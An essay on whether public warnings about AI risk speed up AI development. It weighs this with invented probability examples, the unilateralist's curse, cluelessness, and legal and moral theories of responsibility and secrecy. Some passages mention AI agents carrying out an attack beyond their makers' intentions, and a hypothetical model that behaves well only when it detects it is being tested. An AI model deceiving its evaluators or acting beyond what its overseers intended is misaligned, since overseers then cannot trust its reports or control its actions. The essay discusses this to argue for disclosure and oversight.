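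Earlier warnings gave people a way to interpret the attack. If Richard Seymour was right that the agents weren't rebelling, the attack was mainly a failure of supervision. Someone who had read Bostrom was more likely to see it as a small example of AI pursuing a goal in ways its makers hadn't intended, and to expect larger ones.

Warnings also produced proposals and organisations. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for outside auditors, regulators and a verifiable pause, and the companies proposed versions of all three in 2026. METR, which helped investigate the attack, began as part of a research group founded by Paul Christiano, who had worried for years about losing control of AI. Without such groups, OpenAI might have been the only source of information about what its agents had done.

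Dividing the credit for a slowdown between warnings and incidents makes little sense if the warnings made the incidents more persuasive. Suppose an incident alone has a 30 per cent chance of producing a serious slowdown, a decade of warnings alone has a 5 per cent chance, and the two together have a 60 per cent chance. Removing the incident lowers the chance by 55 percentage points, and removing the warnings lowers it by 30. These reductions add up to 85 points, more than the original 60, because each made the other more effective. In this invented example, warnings could seem to have failed for ten years and still double the chance that the first serious incident leads to a serious slowdown.

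The warnings could also have had the opposite effect, by making people who remembered the fuss over GPT-2 slower to believe that an AI had done something dangerous. The companies' employees, who had more access to the evidence than the public did, showed little sign of this in 2026. The effect more plausibly explains the disbelief of officials such as Trump, who had heard years of predictions.

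## How should the benefits of a warning be weighed against acceleration?

Warnings may have helped start OpenAI, but they may also have helped people demand a slowdown in 2026. One way to judge whether they were worth it is to compare the estimated probability of catastrophe with and without them.

Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody warns about it. Warnings lead companies and governments to take precautions, which cut the chance by a fifth, to 16 per cent. But the warnings also make AGI arrive sooner, and each year of lost preparation adds one percentage point. If AGI arrives two years sooner, the chance of catastrophe is 18 per cent, so the warnings still reduce the risk. If it arrives four years sooner, the chance is back to 20 per cent.

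The break-even acceleration, in years, is the number of points the precautions save divided by the number each year of preparation is worth. If the precautions saved only two points, two years of acceleration would cancel the benefit. If instead a year of preparation were worth only half a point, it would take eight years. The estimates and guesses of the real speed-up quoted earlier ranged from a few months to seven years, so they fall on both sides of the four-year break-even.

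The arithmetic also assumes that the precautions don't reduce the risk added by haste. If they cut that risk by a fifth too, four years of acceleration would leave the chance at 0.8 × 24, or 19.2 per cent, and the break-even point would be five years. A year is also not a very good unit of preparation, because the work done in it depends on the number of researchers. Ten safety researchers working for twenty years do 200 researcher-years of work, while fifty working for sixteen years do 800. But if the extra researchers are already counted among the precautions, treating a lost year as less harmful because of them would count them twice.

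Warnings look worse if they also attract competitors. Suppose the extra rivalry makes every developer hurry and adds three percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Two years of acceleration would then leave that chance at 21 per cent, and just one year would be enough to cancel the benefit of the warning. But in the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team can raise the danger or lower it, so it is uncertain whether to add points or subtract them.

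### If earlier arrival also brings benefits

So far the example has treated a year of acceleration only as a loss, but Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a superintelligence that went well might save people who will die without it. He compares developing one to risky surgery for a fatal condition. His models take a "person-affecting" view, which considers how things go for people who exist now and gives no weight to bringing future people into existence. On that view, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

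A rough calculation shows how much this could change the example. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would end those deaths at once, and that it has about an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Each year of acceleration then saves an expected 0.6 per cent of the people now alive, but the lost preparation raises the chance that everybody dies by one percentage point. The net expected loss from a year of acceleration falls from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and the break-even point rises from four years to ten. If a year of preparation reduced the risk by only half a percentage point, acceleration would be a net benefit, and a person-affecting critic would worry more about warnings that slowed AI down than about warnings that sped it up.

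Someone who also cares about future generations will get a very different answer, because extinction would prevent every later life, while a year's delay would forgo only a year's benefits. The break-even point then falls back to about four years. Bostrom acknowledges in a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out how to minimise existential risk, which would matter to an overall judgement. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom's models are supposed to represent. He is 58, and writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone on whether he lives to 65.

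Companies might also offset the benefit of precautions by going faster. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more. It concludes that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk. In its worked example, companies that accept a 20 per cent risk might respond to better precautions by launching AGI four years sooner, which would bring the risk back to 20 per cent.

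### All warnings and one more warning

These calculations compare a world with warnings to a world without any, but nobody deciding whether to speak today can choose between those worlds. Suppose all past warnings together saved four points but brought AGI forward by five years, for a net loss of one point. A new open letter might bring AGI forward by one more day, losing about 0.003 points, and prompt precautions that save 0.01. The letter would then be worth sending even though past warnings did more harm than good overall, because staying quiet now would not undo the five years of acceleration.

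The reverse is also possible. Early warnings may have done a lot of good, while the hundredth open letter mostly bores people. Either way, it doesn't matter much that a single letter has a tiny effect, because its benefits and harms are both tiny and the question is which is larger. If 1,000 people each bring AGI forward by a day and achieve nothing else, AGI arrives nearly three years sooner with no benefit in return.

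Acceleration may have been a greater danger when AGI was obscure. An investor could then learn something new from a warning, and by Mallaby's account Hassabis had no alternative to Thiel, so DeepMind might not have existed without a few million dollars from him. Companies have since committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI, and nearly everyone with money to invest has heard that it may be very powerful. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra $1 billion a year in an industry that spends $500 billion a year would speed up progress by 0.2 per cent, which is less than four days over five years.

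But a lost year may do more harm now. If an early investment made every stage of AI development happen a year sooner, researchers would still have as much time between the first capable chatbots and AGI. A crash programme that began today would shorten that interval. If AGI is five years away, losing a year removes a fifth of the time left to study models like today's and write rules for them.

Governments could also still accelerate AI greatly. The United States hasn't started the AGI programme that its commission recommended in 2024, and there is little sign that China has one. If a warning persuaded either government to start one, that could accelerate AI far more than another billion dollars from investors. So the claim that acceleration is now a smaller worry is persuasive about investors and founders, but not about officials. The claim also leaves out the benefits of warnings, which,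 like the acceleration, may have been larger in the early years, when a few writers could help to create a field of safety research.

### The unilateralist's curse

A person who has done this calculation may still have got it wrong, and other people are doing it too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a problem even if all of them want only what is best for everyone, because the one who acts may be the one who most overestimated the benefit. The problem resembles an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Stuart Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

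Suppose four employees of an AI company know what an unreleased model can do, and each considers describing it in a public warning. The warning would do harm, and its true value is −1. Each employee estimates that value with an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and speaks if the estimate is positive. Each therefore has about a 16 per cent chance of speaking. The chance that all four stay silent is 0.84⁴, or about 50 per cent, so the chance that at least one speaks is also about 50 per cent. With ten employees, it rises to 82 per cent.

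A person who understands this should ask for better evidence before acting alone. In an example with four people whose action is as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each should act only if they estimate its value at more than 1, rather than more than 0. This cuts the chance of a harmful warning from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. It would rarely prevent a helpful one, since at least one of the four would still speak 94 per cent of the time if the true value were +1.

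People can also compare their reasons, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go and act on the result. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss whether it was safe. They kept to the agreement until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines for resuming the work.

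None of this gives people much reason to keep quiet about AI once others have spoken. In the model, the outcome depends only on whether at least one person acts. When Jacob Coxon posted his thread in September 2026, other people had been making its central claim for more than twenty years, so the claim was public whether or not he posted. He would have needed more caution if he had revealed the abilities of a secret AI model, because he might have been the first to do that.

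Repeating a warning could still do harm by drawing attention to an idea, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. If 1,000 people consider repeating a slightly harmful warning, with the same errors as before, about 160 will wrongly decide that it does good. A would-be warner therefore needs to count the votes of those who stayed silent as well as those who spoke, although some of the silent may be protecting their salaries or shares instead of judging what is best for everyone. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which 1,200 employees signed, was closer to a vote than Coxon's resignation, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues read it and refused to sign.

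The outcome of the imaginary vote also depends on who takes part. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have voted against leaking them, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that many outsiders might have voted in favour. If AI could kill everyone, there is a good case for giving everyone a vote, and most people would presumably want to know about the danger.

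The curse can also produce too much silence. Suppose four experts must all agree before publishing a joint warning that would do good. If each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one of them will block it about half the time. A company in which several managers can each veto a publication has the same problem.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong essay, argues that society already discourages dissent enough through punishment, loyalty and the loss of funding and promotions. It gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who told his colleagues to disinfect their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm historically. A reader replied that the past is a poor guide because inventions can now have irreversible effects. That is true, but it is a better argument against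 building a dangerous AI than against writing about one. If several companies can each build superintelligence, the one that most underrates the danger is likely to build it first.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers have raised a deeper doubt about whether anyone can weigh consequences at all. James Lenman used it to argue against consequentialism, the theory that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* summarizes his argument. Many actions affect which people will exist, and those people go on to affect countless others. On this argument, the consequences of our actions are mostly enormous and impossible to predict, and the ones we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

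A warning that millions of people read changes how each of them spends a few minutes, and therefore when some of them conceive a child and which child they have. Those children might include a future tyrant or someone who prevents a war.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), agrees that such effects are real and that we can't expect them to cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the numbers of good and bad effects will typically differ by around 100. But we have no more reason to expect a tyrant if we speak than if we stay silent. These unknown effects therefore don't change the difference in expected value, and we can decide by the effects we have reason to expect. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

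She is more troubled by what she calls complex cluelessness. This arises when we have reasons to think one action's unforeseen consequences will be systematically better, different reasons to think the other's will be, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments about whether a larger population is good or bad.

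Warnings about AI fit this description closely. They may attract builders, money and governments, but also produce laws, safety research and caution. The worked example weighed these effects by assuming that each year of acceleration loses one point, but nobody has measured that figure. A careful person might keep several sets of probabilities in mind rather than choose one. Under one set, the warnings bring two years of acceleration and save two points overall, while under another they bring five years and lose one point.

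Greaves considers three rules for someone in this position:

- An action is permissible unless some alternative is better on every set of probabilities. The warner may then speak or stay silent.
- An action is permissible only if no alternative is better on any set. The warner may then do neither, which is awkward, since she has to do one or the other.
- An action is definitely permissible if no alternative is better on every set, and definitely wrong if on every set some alternative is better, but these verdicts hold only where all the sets agree about what is permissible. Here they disagree, so it is indeterminate whether she may speak.

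Greaves thinks an approach like the third comes closest to explaining why such decisions feel uncomfortable. But she points out that people face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a job, have children or vote on going to war, and mostly learn to live with it.

Simon Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, suggests reducing the uncertainty by separating effects that depend on a long chain of coincidences, like the tyrant's birth, from those that would occur in a wide range of circumstances. We can ignore the first kind and study the second. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, looked at four ways giving out mosquito nets might do harm, such as making mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, and concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits.

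Researchers could study some effects of AI warnings in the same way, for instance by running the experiment on investors suggested earlier. But Friederich is pessimistic about doing this for existential risks, where there is no long record to study and many effects interact. He notes that merely drawing attention to a neglected risk can alert people who want to cause harm. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails. If it does, even the tyrant example is harder to ignore.

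Even so, cluelessness doesn't justify silence, which also has unknown consequences. A better response is to look for changes that would help under any reasonable set of probabilities. People who disagree about whether a year of preparation is worth half a point or three can still agree that a warning is better if it prompts the same precautions with a year less acceleration, as long as they consider acceleration harmful.

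### Ways to warn

The table compares the main options with a public warning that focuses on how powerful AI will be. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, because nobody has measured these effects.

| Option | Acceleration avoided | Credibility | Scrutiny by outsiders | Public consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | One speaker's share | Suffers if the silence comes out | None | None |
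| Private warning to officials | Much among investors, little among governments | Depends on the speaker's access and motives | Very little | None |
| Public warning that names a rival | None, and probably adds some | Suffers if the rival isn't racing | Full, if the evidence is public | Possible, but fear of the rival may distort it |
| Public warning about danger, without secret capabilities | Some | Harder to establish without a demonstration | Full for published evidence | Possible |
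| Public warning held back until an incident | Most | High | Full for published evidence | Possible, but late |
| Public warning that asks for limits on everyone | Some, and much more if the limits come | Suffers if the speaker keeps racing | Full | Possible |

One person's silence prevents very little acceleration, because companies still advertise their models and politicians still talk about winning the race. If it is mainly worried people who keep quiet, the public hears mostly from enthusiasts. People can't accept or refuse a risk they haven't heard of. Someone who speaks up only after an accident will also have to explain why she hid what she knew, whether or not hiding it was wrong.

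A private warning keeps dangerous details from investors and would-be founders. It can also be more specific than a public one, and a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute can test its claims. But the officials who receive it can also start a national programme. Altman made his claim about a Chinese AGI project to American intelligence officials in private, so outsiders couldn't challenge it. Secrecy also helped protect the mistaken missile gap estimates from challenge. Private warnings are most useful for details that would help an attacker or a competitor, provided the speaker also tells the public that a danger exists.

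Speakers can publicly explain why nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and leave out which laboratory is ahead and how it got there. This gives competitors less to act on, but it may also persuade fewer people. Roosevelt, for example, committed large sums to the atomic bomb only after the British described one in detail. Speakers might be able to use evidence of harm, such as the strontium in children's teeth or the attack on Hugging Face, instead of evidence of how powerful the technology is.

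The odds of disaster a speaker gives also matter, because a high chance of disaster means a lower chance of getting the prize. In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argues that people do damage when they ask others to worry about AI even if the chance of disaster is really small. He would rather they say that AI is the listener's most likely cause of death. That claim may well attract fewer investors, but only people who believe it can honestly make it. Exaggerating also makes the next warning harder to believe, as the model of distrusted warnings suggests.

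Soares also approves of developers who say openly that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that they are trying to build it because they would do it better than the next person. Saying this is more honest than pretending there is no danger, but it also gives the next founder an excuse to do the same.

Speakers who were worried before they had anything to sell are harder to dismiss. According to openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that calling talk of extinction a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concern predated companies like OpenAI and Anthropic by decades. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. That history shows where the concern came from, but not whether any particular executive is sincere.

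A warning given after an incident accelerates the race less, because everybody has already seen what the technology can do. It is also easier to believe. But waiting means people miss the chance to take precautions earlier, and the incident could itself be the catastrophe. Delay can also suit the speaker, as with the letter on regulation that Altman wanted to hold back in 2015.

What a speaker asks for may matter as much as how she describes the danger. A speaker who says "China is ahead, so we need a programme" is asking for acceleration, and one who says "Careful people should build it first" is inviting new competitors. A request for testing, public reporting or a pause that every developer can verify gives listeners a way to act on their fear without joining the race.

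Krueger told the parliamentarians that AI executives were scared of what they were about to build and wanted something to defuse the race, but generally didn't believe that was possible. If he is right, frightening them further would achieve little because, like the imaginary investor, they would first need reason to believe that a rival might stop too.

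## Is the person who warns responsible for what others do in response?

Suppose a researcher gives a talk about the dangers of superintelligence, and a billionaire in the audience founds a laboratory to build it. The talk has sped up AI development, but the speaker can say that she asked for caution and he ignored her. Defenders of public warnings can support her with a rule from criminal law and a principle from Catholic moral philosophy.

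### When somebody else makes the choice

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré write that the law normally relieves a person of criminal responsibility for creating a situation that someone else deliberately exploits. This rule applies if the second person acts freely, knows what he is doing and isn't working with the first. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, discusses the case of Kennedy, who supplied a drug user with a syringe of heroin. The user injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because the user had made his own decision.

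Honoré later defended the idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. He argued that if we had to share every outcome with everyone who made it possible, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to her parents, teachers and doctor, and nothing would be distinctively hers. The same goes for failures, so a founder who takes credit for his company can't easily blame a blogger for it.

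This defence suits warnings better than most other speech, because a warning helps the listener make an informed choice. The billionaire now knows that the machine might escape his control. An enthusiast who described only its power would have left him partly ignorant. Someone who wrongly tells a government that its rival is racing has a weaker defence still, even if the mistake is honest, because the officials who act on the claim don't know the real situation.

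But suppose the speaker knows what this billionaire will do. At dinner the night before, he told her that if AI was half as powerful as people said, he would pay to build it before anyone else could. She gives the talk anyway, with him in the front row.

Under Hart and Honoré's rule, the speaker's knowledge seems to change nothing, because the billionaire's choice is as free and informed as it would have been if they had never met. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued instead that the more expectable the second person's reaction is, the less likely it is to break the connection with what the first person did. *Novus Actus and Beyond* interprets this as covering both reactions that people in general would expect and those that the first person expects because of special information. The speaker had such information, so on Feinberg's test the billionaire's free choice doesn't automatically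 clear her.

Feinberg also considered how strong a push the second person needed. In the case of Wallace, a woman poured acid over her former lover and left him in such constant pain that he eventually asked Belgian doctors to end his life. Only an extreme injury could have brought him to that choice, so the article concludes that his death was her doing as well as his, although the jury didn't convict her of murder. The billionaire needed only a talk to prompt him, so his own ambition mostly explains his laboratory.

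However, someone who exploits a weakness on purpose is still responsible, even if the victim needed little pushing. In another case, a man named Field secretly drugged his victim for months to make him doubt his sanity, then plied him with whisky, hoping that he would drink himself to death. The victim died, and the Court of Appeal upheld Field's conviction for murder. The speaker knows about the billionaire's ambition but doesn't want to exploit it, so she is less responsible than Field but more responsible than a speaker who didn't know who was listening.

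Most people who have warned about AI were closer to the ignorant speaker. Bostrom discussed the danger of a race in *Superintelligence*, so he could foresee that some reader might try to win one, but he couldn't know which reader would. If a warner does bear some responsibility, that doesn't reduce the founder's. Similarly, a doctor whose gross negligence kills a wounded patient may be guilty of a crime even though the attacker is still responsible for the death.

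### Foreseen but not intended

The speaker can also say that she never intended anyone to build a laboratory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the principle at least to Thomas Aquinas and lists four conditions. The aim and the means must both be justified, the agent must not intend the bad consequence, and the good must be proportionate to the bad.

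One way to tell whether she intended the laboratory is to ask whether her plan would have failed without it. If the billionaire had fallen ill and given up the idea, she would have been relieved, so she didn't intend it, even though she was almost certain the billionaire would go ahead.

The other conditions are harder for her to meet. Since she expects the talk to lead to a particular laboratory, not just a vague chance of acceleration, she needs a larger benefit to justify it. Daily Philosophy's *The Principle of Double Effect* adds that people should keep the harm as small as they can, for instance by choosing the safer of two vaccines. If she could have given the same talk a week later, when the billionaire was abroad, double effect doesn't excuse a harm she could so easily have avoided. She would have a better excuse if he was bound to read about the talk in the newspapers anyway.

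Some people who warn of a danger can't use this defence, because they are asking for acceleration. Aschenbrenner, in calling for a state AI project, and Einstein, in his letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, both urged a government to move faster. Either request might have been right, but only if the rival was dangerous enough to justify a programme.

Double effect also rules out hoping for a small AI disaster that would frighten governments into acting. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argued that such choices are especially hard to justify because they involve treating the victims as available for one's own purposes. Someone who issues a warning and merely foresees that it may put the public in more danger isn't using the public in that way.

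### George the chemist

Consequentialists reject both defences because they don't think it matters whether another person's choice comes between an action and its consequences. If the speaker could foresee that her talk would lead to the laboratory, they count the laboratory against the talk, just as they would count a fire against her if she had started it herself.

The philosopher Bernard Williams criticised this view in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* because it makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. He called this "negative responsibility". The doctrine doesn't particularly favour silence. The speaker would be responsible for the billionaire's laboratory if she gave her talk, and if she didn't, she would be responsible for the absence of any safety measures it would have prompted. A critic who uses the doctrine to blame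 Yudkowsky for OpenAI must also blame those who kept quiet in the 2000s for safety research that nobody began. Which of them did worse would then depend on the probable effects of speaking and of keeping quiet.

Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the research will continue without him and that, if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue it more zealously. Williams thought a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should accept, and he thought that answer was wrong.

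Williams objected that George's opposition to these weapons might be part of what his life was about, yet the utilitarian calculation required him to set it aside because of what somebody else wanted to do. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning his wholeness as a person who acts from his own convictions. The objection doesn't depend on George feeling guilty, since a utilitarian could add his guilt to the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* adds that Williams thought utilitarianism was wrong about what it is for an action to be somebody's own, not just about what to do in a particular case.

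The colleague's argument closely resembles the argument for founding a careful AI company, so George is most like a worried researcher whom such a company wants to hire. But Williams's objection also supports the person who warns. If she has spent her career telling people that AI is dangerous, and must now stop because an ambitious man might misuse what she says, his ambitions would determine what she does with her life.

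Williams would also reject the claim that her talk made the man build anything. In another of his examples, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free the other nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one. Williams wrote that if Jim refused and the captain told him, "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Founders who claim that a warning or a rival left them no choice deserve the same reply.

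Williams still thought that Jim should probably shoot. He suggested that the two cases might differ partly because Jim's prisoners are standing in front of him, while the people George's weapons might kill are hypothetical or elsewhere. A speaker who was confident that her talk would lead to everybody's death would be more like Jim, and she would find it hard to justify the talk by appealing to her integrity. As Williams said, the prisoners quite properly have no interest in Jim's integrity. But nearly all real warners are much more like George, because they expect at most a small chance that their warnings will make AGI arrive slightly sooner.

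Even if the warner did nothing wrong, she can reasonably feel bad about the laboratory she helped to inspire. Williams described a driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be obtuse to tell him not to feel bad, because he was still the one who did it. Einstein's regret about his letter to Roosevelt may have been of this kind. The warner might similarly feel that she should do more than other people to make the laboratory safe, without thinking that she should have stayed silent.

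### Silence for the public's own good

Most people who hear a warning can't start an AI lab, but they would still be in danger if somebody else did. An expert who keeps quiet to protect the public leaves people unable to ask their government to intervene or refuse to work on the technology, and decides for them whether its benefits are worth the risk. Someone with a fatal illness might want superintelligence soon, as Bostrom's surgery argument suggests, while a healthy parent of young children might prefer to wait.

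A warning that speeds up AI development also exposes people to a risk they haven't agreed to. But if they know about the danger, they can at least object to the acceleration. Unlike a driver who learns that her brakes are faulty, they can do little to protect themselves individually, so the information is useful mainly because they can act on it politically.

The philosopher Sissela Bok, quoted in Lee's *Bok: Secrets vs. Lies*, defines keeping a secret as intentionally blocking information from reaching someone. By this definition, a company that forbids its staff to mention a failed safety test is keeping a secret, but a professor who decides against writing another article about extinction is not, because anyone can buy *Superintelligence* and read about the risk.

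Bok holds that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. That seems to allow experts to stay silent about AI danger, but they would find it difficult to do so without lying. If a journalist asks an expert whether AI could kill everyone, and she thinks it could, she would be lying if she said no, and declining to comment would sound like a yes.

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave the classic defence of moral secrecy in *The Methods of Ethics*. He argued that it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, or to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others, and that this doctrine should itself be kept fairly secret. Williams condemned the idea as "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to the outlook of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick on the grounds that consequentialism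 does seem to imply his view.

Sidgwick's examples of celibacy and lying show why one expert's silence differs from a policy of silence. He observed that the human race would die out if everybody were celibate, but that people may openly choose celibacy because most others will want to marry anyway. If everyone agreed that people could lie when they liked, however, the feeling against lying would fade. An expert who would rather do research than campaign is like the person who chooses celibacy. She can say so openly because plenty of other people will go on warning, but if all the experts agreed to keep quiet, nobody would be left to warn in their place.

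Immanuel Kant proposed the opposite test, that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. "Experts should hide the dangers of AI so that investors don't realise how powerful it will be" fails this test, because announcing it would tell the investors. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that failing the test doesn't prove a policy unjust, since a police raid on the mafia may be just even though the police can't announce its date beforehand.

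However, the police can publish a general rule about when they keep operations secret, and citizens can debate it. AI researchers could likewise publish a rule that they will disclose what the danger is, withhold technical details that would help someone build or misuse a system, and let an independent body check what they withheld. Publishing that rule wouldn't defeat its purpose. Nobody could write a similar rule for hiding the danger itself, because people would need to know about the danger to judge whether the rule was reasonable.

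A follower of Sidgwick needn't care whether the public could accept the rule. But Sidgwick himself was cautious about secrecy. He thought concealment usually damages people's habits of truthfulness, and that it is generally better for harmful acts to become known, because people can't condemn what they haven't heard about. He would permit some acts only if the agent could reasonably expect perfect secrecy, and such secrecy isn't possible for a danger people have been warning about for more than twenty years.

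### The company that warns and builds

AI companies have much weaker excuses than the speaker. Somebody she didn't control decided to start the new laboratory, whereas a company's own managers decide to train a more powerful model. Those managers also follow their rivals closely and can often predict how they will react to a new product. On Feinberg's test, that makes it harder for the managers to disclaim responsibility by blaming their rivals.

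Double effect doesn't do much to excuse AI companies that issue warnings either. The speaker's plan would have worked just as well if nobody had built any AI, but a company that sells AI needs its models to improve. Its managers may not want a catastrophe, or even a race, but they intend to build more capable AI, and they profit from doing so.

AI companies know more than outsiders and can do more about the danger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Honoré describes a proposal by the American judge Richard Posner to place legal responsibility on whoever could have avoided a loss most cheaply. An outsider can be sure of not speeding up AI only by keeping quiet, which may do more harm than good. A company can test a model for longer, postpone a release or decide not to train the next one. These choices may cost it a lot of money, but nobody else can make them more cheaply.

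Suppose a company finds that its new model behaves well only when it detects that someone is testing it. The managers decide to say nothing, on the grounds that the news would reveal how capable the model is and rivals would hurry to catch up. They could be right, since in some models of AI races, developers become less careful when they learn that a competitor is close. Companies also have good reasons to withhold some details, such as the software flaws that Claude Mythos found, until someone has repaired them. But keeping quiet about the model's behaviour also helps the managers avoid bad publicity and new regulations, so outsiders need a way to check whether they are really worried about acceleration.

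A company that says it keeps its findings quiet to avoid spurring on its rivals could still report them in confidence to a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Its rivals would learn nothing unless somebody leaked the report, so if the company won't do even that, fear of its rivals doesn't explain its silence. The managers might answer that officials could react by starting a national AI programme, but a report that a model deceives its testers gives officials little reason to start one. The excuse is also weak if the company already sells its models to the government, because officials can already see what the models can do. And where the law requires companies to report serious safety incidents, as California's does, managers can't cite acceleration as a reason not to.

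Another check is whether the company will slow its own work. Suppose that disclosing the danger would bring AGI forward by one week, and that delaying the company's next model by six weeks would hold back the most advanced AI by four weeks, as in the earlier example. If the company did both, the world would have about three more weeks to prepare. Managers who reject this because the delay would hurt the company too much are putting its position ahead of preventing acceleration.

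The argument that a careful company must stay near the front may give it a reason not to slow down alone, but not a reason to hide the danger from a regulator, who might be able to slow every company down. If competition really prevents a company from pausing when it finds something alarming, the regulator needs to know that too.

A company has even less reason to hide the general danger. Anthropic already mentions existential risks to investors in its prospectus, so it could hardly justify hiding them from the public to keep investors from finding out.

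A company that discloses the danger and then carries on is more honest than one that hides it, but it hasn't obtained anybody's consent. A patient who learns the risks of an operation can refuse it. Someone who reads an AI company's warning can complain, vote or decline to buy the product, but she can't stop the next training run.
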